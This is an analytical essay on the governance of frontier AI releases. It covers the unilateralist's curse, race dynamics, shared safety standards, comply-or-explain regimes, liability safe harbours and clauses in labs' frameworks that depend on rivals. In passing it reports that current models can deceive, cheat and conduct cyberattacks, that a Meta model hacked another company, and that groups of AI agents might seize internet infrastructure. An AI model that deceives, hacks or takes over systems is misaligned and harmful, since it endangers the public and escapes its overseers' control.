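Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes the better objection that society often has later stages that catch an optimist's mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will test whether it is safe. In such cases nobody has to correct for the curse at the start. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. Keeping a model on its own servers gives a developer something like a later stage, because it can still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights removes that option, so it is the strongest case for requiring someone else's agreement first.

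### Shared mistakes and different models

The figure of 58 per cent depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. But they read the same research, hire each other's staff and run many of the same tests. If a popular test for biological risk has a flaw, they will all err in the same direction.

The table shows the effect for the harmful model. In the middle row, half of the variance in each developer's error comes from a source that all five share.

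| Errors in common | At least one of five favours release | A majority favours release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

As the developers' errors become more alike, the curse weakens, but so does the benefit of consulting other developers. If all five make exactly the same mistake, consulting all of them is no more informative than consulting one. This is a problem for shared standards, which usually aim to have everyone run the same tests. A standard that required a common minimum of tests and encouraged each company to add its own would keep more of the benefit of a second opinion.

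The calculation also assumes that all five developers are judging the same thing. This is true if they have all made the same dangerous discovery, and roughly true if they are considering publishing the weights of models with similar abilities. It is less true if they are judging five separate models, because each developer knows its own model best. Suppose the developer's error has a standard deviation of 1 as before, but its four rivals see only a summary of the test results and their errors are typically twice as large. A majority vote of the five then releases the harmful model 13 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent if the developer decides alone. If the rivals' errors are three times as large, the vote is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the developer would do better to ignore them. Deferring to other companies therefore makes sense only if they, or an auditor they trust,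 can examine the model properly.

If the release would be catastrophic, with V at −3 instead of −1, and the errors stay the same size, the chance that at least one of five developers releases the model falls below 1 per cent, because few people overlook something so obviously terrible. But errors may well grow with the stakes. Armstrong points out that rare disasters leave little data, so estimates of them rest on theory and differ widely. If the standard deviation of the errors is also 3, the chance goes back up to 58 per cent. How much this argument matters for the worst risks depends on whether a very dangerous model would look very dangerous before release, and nobody has good evidence about that.

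### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Two developers recently faced a decision much like the one in the model. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings.

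Either company could have published alone, and the other's silence would then have achieved nothing. If publication would have been a mistake of size −1, the chance of it happening would have been 16 per cent with one company and 29 per cent with two judging independently.

Publishing an attack is a defensible choice in cryptography, because cryptographers come to trust a system when people have tried to break it and failed, and keeping an attack secret leaves users unwarned. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The December weaknesses do affect cryptography in use, although both companies think there is no immediate threat to the public. The companies told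 the public that the weaknesses exist and that newer standards avoid them, without explaining how to exploit them.

The case has limits as an example of private agreement. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, so they had some outside oversight. Secrecy also meant giving up fairly little, because neither company makes its living from breaking codes. The agreement was to withhold findings rather than models. The companies are adding safeguards so that their models will not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but the statement does not promise to delay a release.

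The two companies' silence can only help temporarily. If they made such discoveries separately, a third company may too, and they note that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

No shared standard required any of this, so people who favour letting developers decide for themselves can also cite the case. But two companies already talking to the same government could settle the matter by consultation. A dozen companies in several countries would find that much harder, and if only one of them published, the effort would fail.

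### The race to release

So far the developers have disagreed about what is safe, but competition can cause trouble even when they agree. Suppose two of them have similar models ready, and both know that the safeguards need another two months. The numbers below stand for everything each company cares about, including profit, reputation and the harm its model might do.

| | B waits | B releases now |
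|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A does better by releasing, because 4 is more than 3. If B releases, A does better by releasing too, because 1 is more than 0. B reasons in the same way, so both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. This can happen even if neither company is reckless, and a company that waited out of principle would get nothing if the other released.

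Now suppose that a company that releases while the other waits incurs a penalty of 2, such as a fine or a loss of customers. Releasing alone then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from waiting, so once both companies are waiting, neither has a reason to release. The penalty has to be greater than 1 to have this effect.

Even with the penalty, A is better off releasing if it expects B to release. Askell and colleagues show how to work out how much trust A needs in order to wait. Let p be the chance A gives to B waiting. Waiting is worth 3p to A, and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Waiting is better when p is more than one half, so A has to think B more likely than not to keep its word. Without the penalty, releasing is worth 3p + 1, which is always 1 more than waiting, so no amount of trust would help. If the penalty of 2 applied to every early release, even when both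 companies broke the agreement, then A would get −1 by releasing after B did and 0 by waiting. Each company would do best to wait whatever it expected the other to do. A standard that penalizes every early release therefore needs much less trust than one that penalizes only the first company to defect, provided that somebody is still willing to impose the penalty when everyone has broken the rule.

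Real companies meet at launch after launch, which gives each of them more to lose by cheating if the others can detect it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams racing to build the first transformative AI, each able to gain speed by skimping on safety. More teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the paper also finds that information can increase the danger, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that can only guess. Developers who agree to share safety results might therefore want to keep quiet about how soon they could launch.

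People in the industry describe their situation similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. We would expect that statement from a company in the table that prefers 3 to 1 and fears getting 0.

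But the numbers in the table are assumptions. If releasing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, waiting would be stable without any penalty. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants to a market often do better than the first, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also argue that drug companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs too expensive to sell.

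OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is evidence that a developer can resist the pressure to release. At the start of the month, it announced that only trusted testers would at first have access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to impress Wall Street at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the model's successor. However, it was under heavy public scrutiny when it did so, and it already had another strong model on sale. The pressure is probably greatest on a company that has nothing else new to sell and whose rival is about to launch.

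The table also leaves out the public. Two companies that agree to wait both gain, but they would also both gain by agreeing to raise prices at their customers' expense. Competition law exists to stop agreements of that sort, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that it may also deter agreements that would make people safer. The race argument therefore justifies binding a developer only when waiting would also benefit customers and bystanders.

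### Amodei's case for common standards

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argues largely from the race between AI developers, which he says matters because it endangers outsiders. He had changed his mind since the start of the year. Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January he thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because authoritarian states would carry on regardless.

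He gives two reasons for changing his view. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. The damage was small, but he argues that a group of AI agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. By September 2027 it should be clear whether the timing of this forecast was right.

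He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He thinks that if developers used a delay to do an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of ability, it could greatly reduce the risk.

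The outside evaluators that Anthropic accepted are the first step of his plan. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree to common safety standards and to limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", and in the third, their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In the two-developer game, the evaluators give each company better grounds for trusting the others, and the common standards let all of them wait together. Anthropic could take the first step alone because it loses little if nobody follows. It would lose a great deal by slowing down alone, which is why he wants the second step to be collective. He adds that some kinds of coordination raise legal problems and would need the government's support. Altman responded, according to ABC News, that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

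Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it. Anthropic had recently been profitable for two quarters in a row. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. A developer's self-interest doesn't affect whether the argument about the game is sound, but it is a stronger reason to question the terms of an agreement. A limit on how fast everyone may advance tends to keep the leader in front, but if every model must instead meet a safety condition before release, a company that is behind can overtake by meeting it sooner.

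By November, Amodei was placing more weight on law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself and a generally slower pace at the frontier. The essay also contains the best reply to his own argument about the race, which is a "Race to the Top" where a company that behaves well attracts better staff and its rivals copy it to keep theirs. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. If the effect is as strong as he believes, a developer loses less by waiting alone than the table suggests. He still considers the race to the bottom very real and wants the law to slow everyone down.

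## When should a developer be free to depart from the consensus?

Amodei's "Race to the Top" requires that companies be free to do more for safety than their rivals have agreed to. Other companies will want to do less than an agreement requires, and will occasionally be right to.

Suppose all the frontier developers have adopted the biological risk test's limit of four workable plans as a shared standard, and a new model scores five. The developer's staff read the five plans and notice that the expert reviewers missed an error, repeated from an old textbook, in two of them. Neither of those two plans would work, so the true score is three. The developer wants to launch the model, but its rivals know only that the model failed the test.

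### What a developer knows about its own model

A developer's staff have usually worked with a model for months before its launch. They know what data went into it, how it behaves on long tasks and which safeguards nearly failed. A shared standard has to rely on tests that every company can run, so it leaves out most of this knowledge. This knowledge can also be a reason not to launch. No agreement prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company shelved it because of its own evaluations.

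Outsiders, however, cannot easily tell whether a developer's claim that the test is wrong is well founded or just convenient. Suppose 100 models fail the test over several years and the test is wrong about 20 of them. All 20 developers will say so. If half of the other 80 say the same, out of wishful thinking or dishonesty, only 20 of the 60 claims will be true. An outside reviewer who accepts every true claim and rejects three quarters of the false ones would approve 30 models, 10 of them by mistake. That is much better than accepting every claim, but an error rate of one in three is still far too high if the companies plan to publish the weights.

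A developer that calls its model more dangerous than the test suggests is easier to believe, because the claim usually loses it sales. Such claims aren't always sincere, though. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, some critics suspected a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. But if outsiders wrongly believe such a claim, the usual result is a delayed launch.

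Private knowledge is therefore a good reason for a company to show its evidence to somebody, but a weaker reason for it to decide alone. Companies reply that the evidence may contain trade secrets, which the Seoul commitments already address. In AGORA's copy, signatories may withhold commercially sensitive information from the public where disclosure would do disproportionate harm, and share it only with trusted actors. Mark Zuckerberg goes further in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, proposing that developers give the government copies of their models saved partway through training and lend it technical staff. A company that can share an unfinished model should also be able to let a reviewer read five plans.

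### The least willing member

Companies that negotiate a standard can refuse to sign it. Suppose five developers would accept at most 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 weeks of testing before a launch. If all five have to agree, the standard will be two weeks.

The White House accord may be an example. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. Six rivals are unlikely to agree so quickly on anything that one of them strongly dislikes. Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator, complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

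This is a strong argument against ceilings. If two weeks were also the most that anyone could demand, the agreement would give four of the five companies an excuse to test less than they were willing to. But the argument doesn't justify letting a company go below two weeks, because even a weak floor constrains a company that would otherwise do no testing. The group could also replace unanimity with a majority vote. Three of the five companies would accept six weeks, so they could set that as the minimum, at the risk that the two least willing companies leave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took a similar risk when they planned a standards body without Meta.

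Freedom to exceed a weak minimum standard may not be worth much if doing so puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Customers and staff sometimes reward caution, so a commentary in Fortune (2026) is too pessimistic when it argues that a company that slows down while its rival carries on "has simply lost ground". But companies will probably stay closer to the minimum than their leaders would like, so its level matters even though any company may exceed it.

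### Rules that keep out newcomers

Established companies can also agree on rules that are too strict, if the strictness mainly hurts others. For example, if the standard requires a $20 million audit of each new model, each audit would cost 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. The smaller company may then give up on frontier models altogether.

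Officials in the Trump administration suspect the large developers of wanting this. They called the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree limits among themselves. But the administration left its own testing framework unpublished, so small companies that had not seen it could not follow or criticise it. Smaller developers resented the framework, which the administration had discussed in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook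 private*.

A general exemption for small companies would be a mistake, because a pathogen is just as dangerous when a start-up's model helped to make it. It makes more sense to let small companies achieve the same result more cheaply, or to base audit fees on revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that members of a standards body should not decide which companies its rules cover. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, but an AI equivalent might begin with only a handful, which could much more easily arrange the rules to suit themselves.

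### Different safeguards and shared mistakes

As with shared tests, if every developer uses the same safeguard, nobody learns whether another would have worked better. The developers' safeguards are also more likely to all fail together. Suppose five companies need a filter for dangerous questions, and any given design has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all five filters fail is 10 per cent if the companies share one design, but 1 in 100,000 if each designs its own and the flaws are independent.

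But variety raises the chance that at least one of the five fails from 10 to 41 per cent. It is valuable for harms that society can withstand as long as some systems keep working. For example, a hospital that has to switch off its AI system can use another company's. But when a single failure is enough to cause the harm, such as a pandemic that somebody starts with one model's help, variety makes that harm about four times as likely.

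The companies can get the benefit of both by each adding its own filter to the shared one. If either filter is enough to stop a dangerous answer, a company fails only when both are flawed. The chance of at least one failure is then 10 per cent of 41 per cent, or about 4 per cent, and the chance that all five fail is one in a million. In this example, a shared minimum that companies can add to works better than either uniformity or complete freedom. Learning which designs work would also require a shared standard for reporting failures, so that they can be compared.

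### Somebody to hold responsible

When a committee approves a launch that goes wrong, each member can say that the others seemed satisfied. A chief executive who decided alone has no such excuse, and the directors can dismiss them. Defenders of discretion fear that a shared standard would let executives avoid blame too, because they could answer every complaint with proof that the model passed.

Aviation shows that a named decision-maker can work within common rules. The captain of an airliner is clearly responsible for the aircraft and can refuse to take off whenever conditions seem unsafe, but cannot take off from a busy airport without clearance. In an in-flight emergency, American captains may break any rule to the extent the emergency requires, though the regulator can demand a written report afterwards.

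Blame also comes too late for the people a release has harmed. The Meta essay says it is not in the world's interest for Zuckerberg or anyone else to be "a sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence. Meta is giving its independent directors power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them, but Zuckerberg could still use his control of the company to replace directors who annoyed him.

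### Are stricter departures always harmless?

The arguments for discretion mostly support being more cautious than the standard requires. They suggest a simple rule under which developers could be stricter than the standard whenever they liked, but laxer only with someone else's agreement. This rule is hard to defend for a medically useful model, because people may die while a cautious developer delays its release.

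Suppose a model helps hospitals recognise blood infections early and would save 200 lives a month. It has passed every shared test, but the developer wants three more months to study a fault that might, at worst, contribute to a disaster killing 100,000 people. The model would save 600 lives in that time, so waiting is worthwhile only if the extra work lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points (0.006 × 100,000 = 600). If the disaster would kill a million people, a reduction of 0.06 points is enough. No developer can estimate such chances that precisely, and a company that chooses to wait may well allow more deaths than it prevents.

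The harm from a delay depends on what rivals do. If another company launches an equally good model after two weeks, the delay leads to about 100 deaths instead of 600. One company's caution usually does less harm than a common rule to wait, because under a common rule no rival releases a model in the meantime. By contrast, if one developer publishes dangerous weights, the restraint of all the others achieves nothing, which is the unilateralist's curse again. This is the best reason for treating stricter and laxer departures from the consensus differently, and a better one than the idea that waiting does no harm.

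The argument that a developer can hold back a model because users can turn to rivals fails when no rival has anything similar. Even then, forcing a company to launch a model that its own engineers distrust would be an odd safety rule, and the engineers could make the launch useless by adding heavy restrictions. Limited access is a better answer. If it takes two weeks to sign contracts with hospitals that treat 80 per cent of the patients, the delay causes about 100 deaths in those two weeks and another 100 among the remaining patients over the following ten weeks. The total of about 200 deaths is 400 fewer than if everyone waits the full twelve weeks. A cautious developer in this position should have to explain why it cannot offer such access and say when it will reconsider.

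Some departures are also hard to classify as stricter or laxer. A company that refuses to let auditors handle its weights is stricter about theft and laxer about testing. One that keeps a model from the public while its own staff use it heavily avoids some dangers but not others, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. And a company can be lax without openly departing from the consensus. The Center for AI Policy criticised Meta's framework for applying certain safeguards only if a model "uniquely" enabled a threat and had all the abilities needed to carry it out, so a model that helped greatly with one important step would not count. Any rule about departures therefore has to cover a company's definitions as well as its launches.

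### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic departed from the consensus towards caution by deciding against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to a group of organisations that build or maintain important software, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

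None of the shared agreements required the restriction, and Anthropic stated that even its own Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it. A company could therefore have followed every written rule and still put the model on general sale that day.

The decision put organisations outside the programme at a disadvantage. Anthropic alone chose the members, who could protect their products first, while a small software firm or a foreign bank outside the programme had to wait for others to fix flaws in the software it depended on. Zuckerberg's essay did not discuss Mythos, but it contains a general objection to withholding such models. He thinks that giving everyone strong cybersecurity tools makes systems safer, because more people can find and repair flaws, and that the most dangerous course is for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

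Who is right depends mainly on timing. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and can use it as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and get millions of people to install it. Limiting access to a model helps if defenders use the time to do that work, but it helps less as rivals catch up. Anthropic had some months before that happened. By September OpenAI was also limiting GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The practice had spread without any rule, which is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top, though both companies had obvious reasons to fear blame for a wave of break-ins.

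### Those who resist a common body

Meta's objection is partly philosophical. Zuckerberg argues that people want different things, so no single AI system could be benevolent to everyone, and that safety comes from a balance of power. In his example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He wants several developers whose models have different values to check each other in the same way.

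He also objects to delay, because he thinks that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable" and that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. He prefers close cooperation between developers and government to a fixed review timetable, though he accepts that more time may be safer when the American lead is long.

The balance of power works where each side can respond to the other, as opposing lawyers do. It works less well for biological weapons, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there are few precedents for judging this risk and says developers should change course if harmful examples appear, but the first example could be a pandemic. His point about time is stronger, since the two-week filter in the earlier example would use up about a quarter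 of a two-month lead. But only a model that failed the test would lose those weeks, so his objection applies more to fixed waiting periods than to safety conditions.

Zuckerberg published the essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The following week he spoke to Trump about the proposed regulator. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), relying on Business Insider, reports that he objected to the plan without asking Trump to drop it, and argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. He even calls in his essay for an industry-wide version of Meta's board review, so he seems to object less to outside checks than to slow ones.

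The administration has been divided. According to 张, in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, David Sacks compares a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where developers would queue for approval of their models. He prefers voluntary ratings like the Motion Picture Association's, and credits the film industry's standards with keeping more intrusive government control away. According to Basu, Trump praised the September accord as "tremendous self-policing". Ratings suit films because viewers can skip a film if they dislike its rating, but they do little for people at risk from a model that somebody else uses.

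The government has sometimes intervened in developers' decisions. Lawfare describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model after release, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped to develop a proposal for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA. Developers who rely on self-policing may have less discretion than they think, because they cannot know in advance when the government will step in.

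The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects on constitutional grounds. FINRA can expel brokers, who usually cannot work without belonging to it. Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that if federal law made membership of an AI equivalent a condition of releasing a model, a private body could keep a developer's model off the market by expelling the developer or blocking the release. Billions of dollars might depend on its decision. American courts limit such arrangements through the private nondelegation doctrine, which forbids the government to give a private actor governmental power without supervising it (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026).

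The word "unsupervised" in that doctrine matters because the government may still enlist private help that it supervises. Lawfare points out that bodies like FINRA write binding rules that are subject to government approval and modification. The Washington Examiner argues that Congress should "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". A private body would test models and recommend action, and a public agency would make the decisions that can shut a company out. Frazier's objection also has little force against a body that companies join voluntarily and can leave without losing the right to release. Cato has been friendlier to that approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House accord "in many ways a positive step". However, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs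 binding enforcement or federal oversight. A body that avoids the constitutional problem by having no power will also have trouble stopping a determined member.

### Comply or explain

The UK Corporate Governance Code lets companies depart from its provisions if they say so publicly and explain why. The code, which grew out of a 1992 report by a committee under Adrian Cadbury, sets out how the boards of large listed companies should work. One provision is that a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company. A company that departs from a provision should give the background and its reasons, describe the effects and, if the departure is temporary, say when it expects to conform.

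In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well. It gave shareholders its reasons and promised that the arrangement would end by 2011. About a fifth of them declined to back him at that summer's annual meeting, but he stayed. He gave up the chief executive's job in 2010 and the chairmanship in January 2011, roughly as promised.

Many explanations are worse than that one. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), studied 245 large British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that did not comply often used stock phrases to explain why, and some gave no informative reason. Britain's Financial Reporting Council was still asking for clearer and more persuasive explanations in 2021. But Arcot and Bruno found in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* that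 companies with genuine reasons for departing performed better than all the others, including those that complied with everything. This does not prove that departing helped them, since well-run companies may simply write better explanations, but it suggests that a rule without exceptions would have wrongly restricted some well-run companies.

The British system relies on shareholders, who read a company's explanation and can vote against directors or sell their shares. They also bear much of the cost of bad governance. But an AI developer's shareholders may gain from an early launch that endangers other people, so an explanation addressed to them would not protect those people. Someone with a reason to care about outsiders has to read it, and has to do so before the launch if the developer's approach is laxer than the consensus.

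In the example of the two faulty plans, the developer would send all five plans to an independent reviewer, along with its argument about the textbook. The reviewer could have new experts grade the plans without telling them which ones were in dispute. If the new experts also arrived at three, the developer could launch with a published note explaining why it had departed from the original score. A developer that wanted to wait despite a passing score would only have to publish its reasons, and could do so after deciding.

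A developer that follows a laxer standard than the consensus should tell other developers too, because they may be relying on the same faulty test. The notice should describe the fault in the test but leave out the launch date, which only the reviewer needs, because news of an approaching launch can make a race worse, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

Permission to depart should also expire, perhaps after three months, so that an exception for one model does not become the company's normal practice. An expiry date is useless once a company has published a model's weights, so a reviewer should demand much better evidence before allowing an exception for that kind of release. If three of five developers ask for the same exception, their standard is probably wrong and they should rewrite it.

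## Can an agreement give a developer more freedom to release?

A shared standard can make a doubtful release easier, even though developers adopt such standards to be more careful. A developer whose model hurts someone may be able to tell a court that it did everything the industry expected. A developer may also have promised certain safeguards only for as long as its rivals use them, or may have to show only that its model adds little to the danger other models already pose.

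### Compliance as a defence

American courts have long been wary of the defense that everyone else does the same thing. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. The Hooper and the Montrose had no working receivers, and few tug companies supplied them at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court still held the tugs' owner liable. Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

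Fifteen years later, in a case about a runaway barge, Hand gave a rough formula for judging precautions. A defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. Suppose a new model passes the biological risk test with three workable plans, one below the limit, but the developer's staff discover that its filter fails on questions in Portuguese. Repairing the filter would delay the launch and cost $50 million in sales. It would also lower the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, preventing $200 million in harm on average. Under Hand's formula, the developer should repair the filter, even if no other company tests its filters in Portuguese.

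Following an industry standard still helps a defendant, because courts usually accept it as evidence of reasonable care and a jury may find it persuasive. In medical cases, American courts have traditionally gone further and let the profession's customs decide what a careful doctor would have done, but AI developers have no such privilege.

A legislature can give compliance more weight by creating a safe harbour, which protects those who follow a stated standard from blame or liability. For example, a 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The law rewards businesses for adopting good practices that the state does not require.

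A safe harbour for AI might similarly persuade a careless developer to start testing. But it would also change the decision about the Portuguese questions. Without the safe harbour, the developer waits, because launching now would gain it $50 million and it expects to pay $200 million in damages. If it were protected, it would expect to pay no damages and would launch. Lawmakers could withhold the protection from companies that knew about a danger, but then companies would have a reason not to look for dangers. To prevent that, the standard would have to require companies to look for dangers as well as run the test.

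### Proposals to protect AI developers

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, a developer must have published safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore protect developers that were negligent but not reckless. The owner of the T.J. Hooper was negligent in this sense, and under a similar rule it could have escaped liability by publishing a safety report.

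Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, private organisations approved by the state would certify developers. An early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Certification is a better condition for legal protection than a report, because somebody checks the developer's work. But if several organisations compete to certify the same few companies, the least demanding one may attract the most business.

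Developers would also gain freedom if a weak national standard displaced stricter state laws. Suppose one state forbids the release of any model that exceeds the limit of four workable plans, while a new federal law requires only that developers publish their test results. If the federal law only sets a minimum, a developer whose model scores nine must satisfy both laws and cannot launch in that state. If the federal law displaces the state law, the developer can publish that score and launch there.

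Congress has considered overriding state laws without putting much in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed his advisers to draft federal legislation that would override many of those laws.

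In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill forbidding large developers to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the governor then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's transparency law. People who want a single national rule argue, with good reason, that a developer can't easily release a model in only 49 states, so the strictest state in effect decides for the whole country. But that is a reason for a national rule that addresses the same danger, which a ban on state laws does not do.

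OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. Harmonised rules could be stricter or laxer than the ones they replace. In practice, a developer's discretion would depend on whether states could still add requirements of their own.

### Promises that depend on rivals

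*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit references to rivals' behaviour in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most detailed clause. It allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with a similarly dangerous capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared that April.

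The last condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it would still let the careful ones weaken their safeguards considerably. Suppose four companies' filters stop 99, 95, 90 and 60 per cent of dangerous requests. If the first three all had OpenAI's clause, each could lower its filter to 61 per cent and remain more protective than the fourth. The share of dangerous requests that get past their filters would rise from 1, 5 and 10 per cent to 39 per cent at all three. The condition about overall risk ought to rule this out, but OpenAI decides for itself whether an increase is meaningful.

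Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a dangerous model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not require a special announcement when that factor changes the outcome of an ordinary judgement.

Google DeepMind's clauses have changed more than once. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, adopting the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.0, published that September, dropped this sentence but still allowed lower security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. It described its security recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier field applied them. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier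 called security a collective-action problem, meaning that one company's effort achieves much less if others do not join in. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Google's argument applies best to theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing Google's. It applies less well to safeguards against misuse, because many people who would never set up a downloaded model will use a popular service.

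### Anthropic's revised policy

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate.

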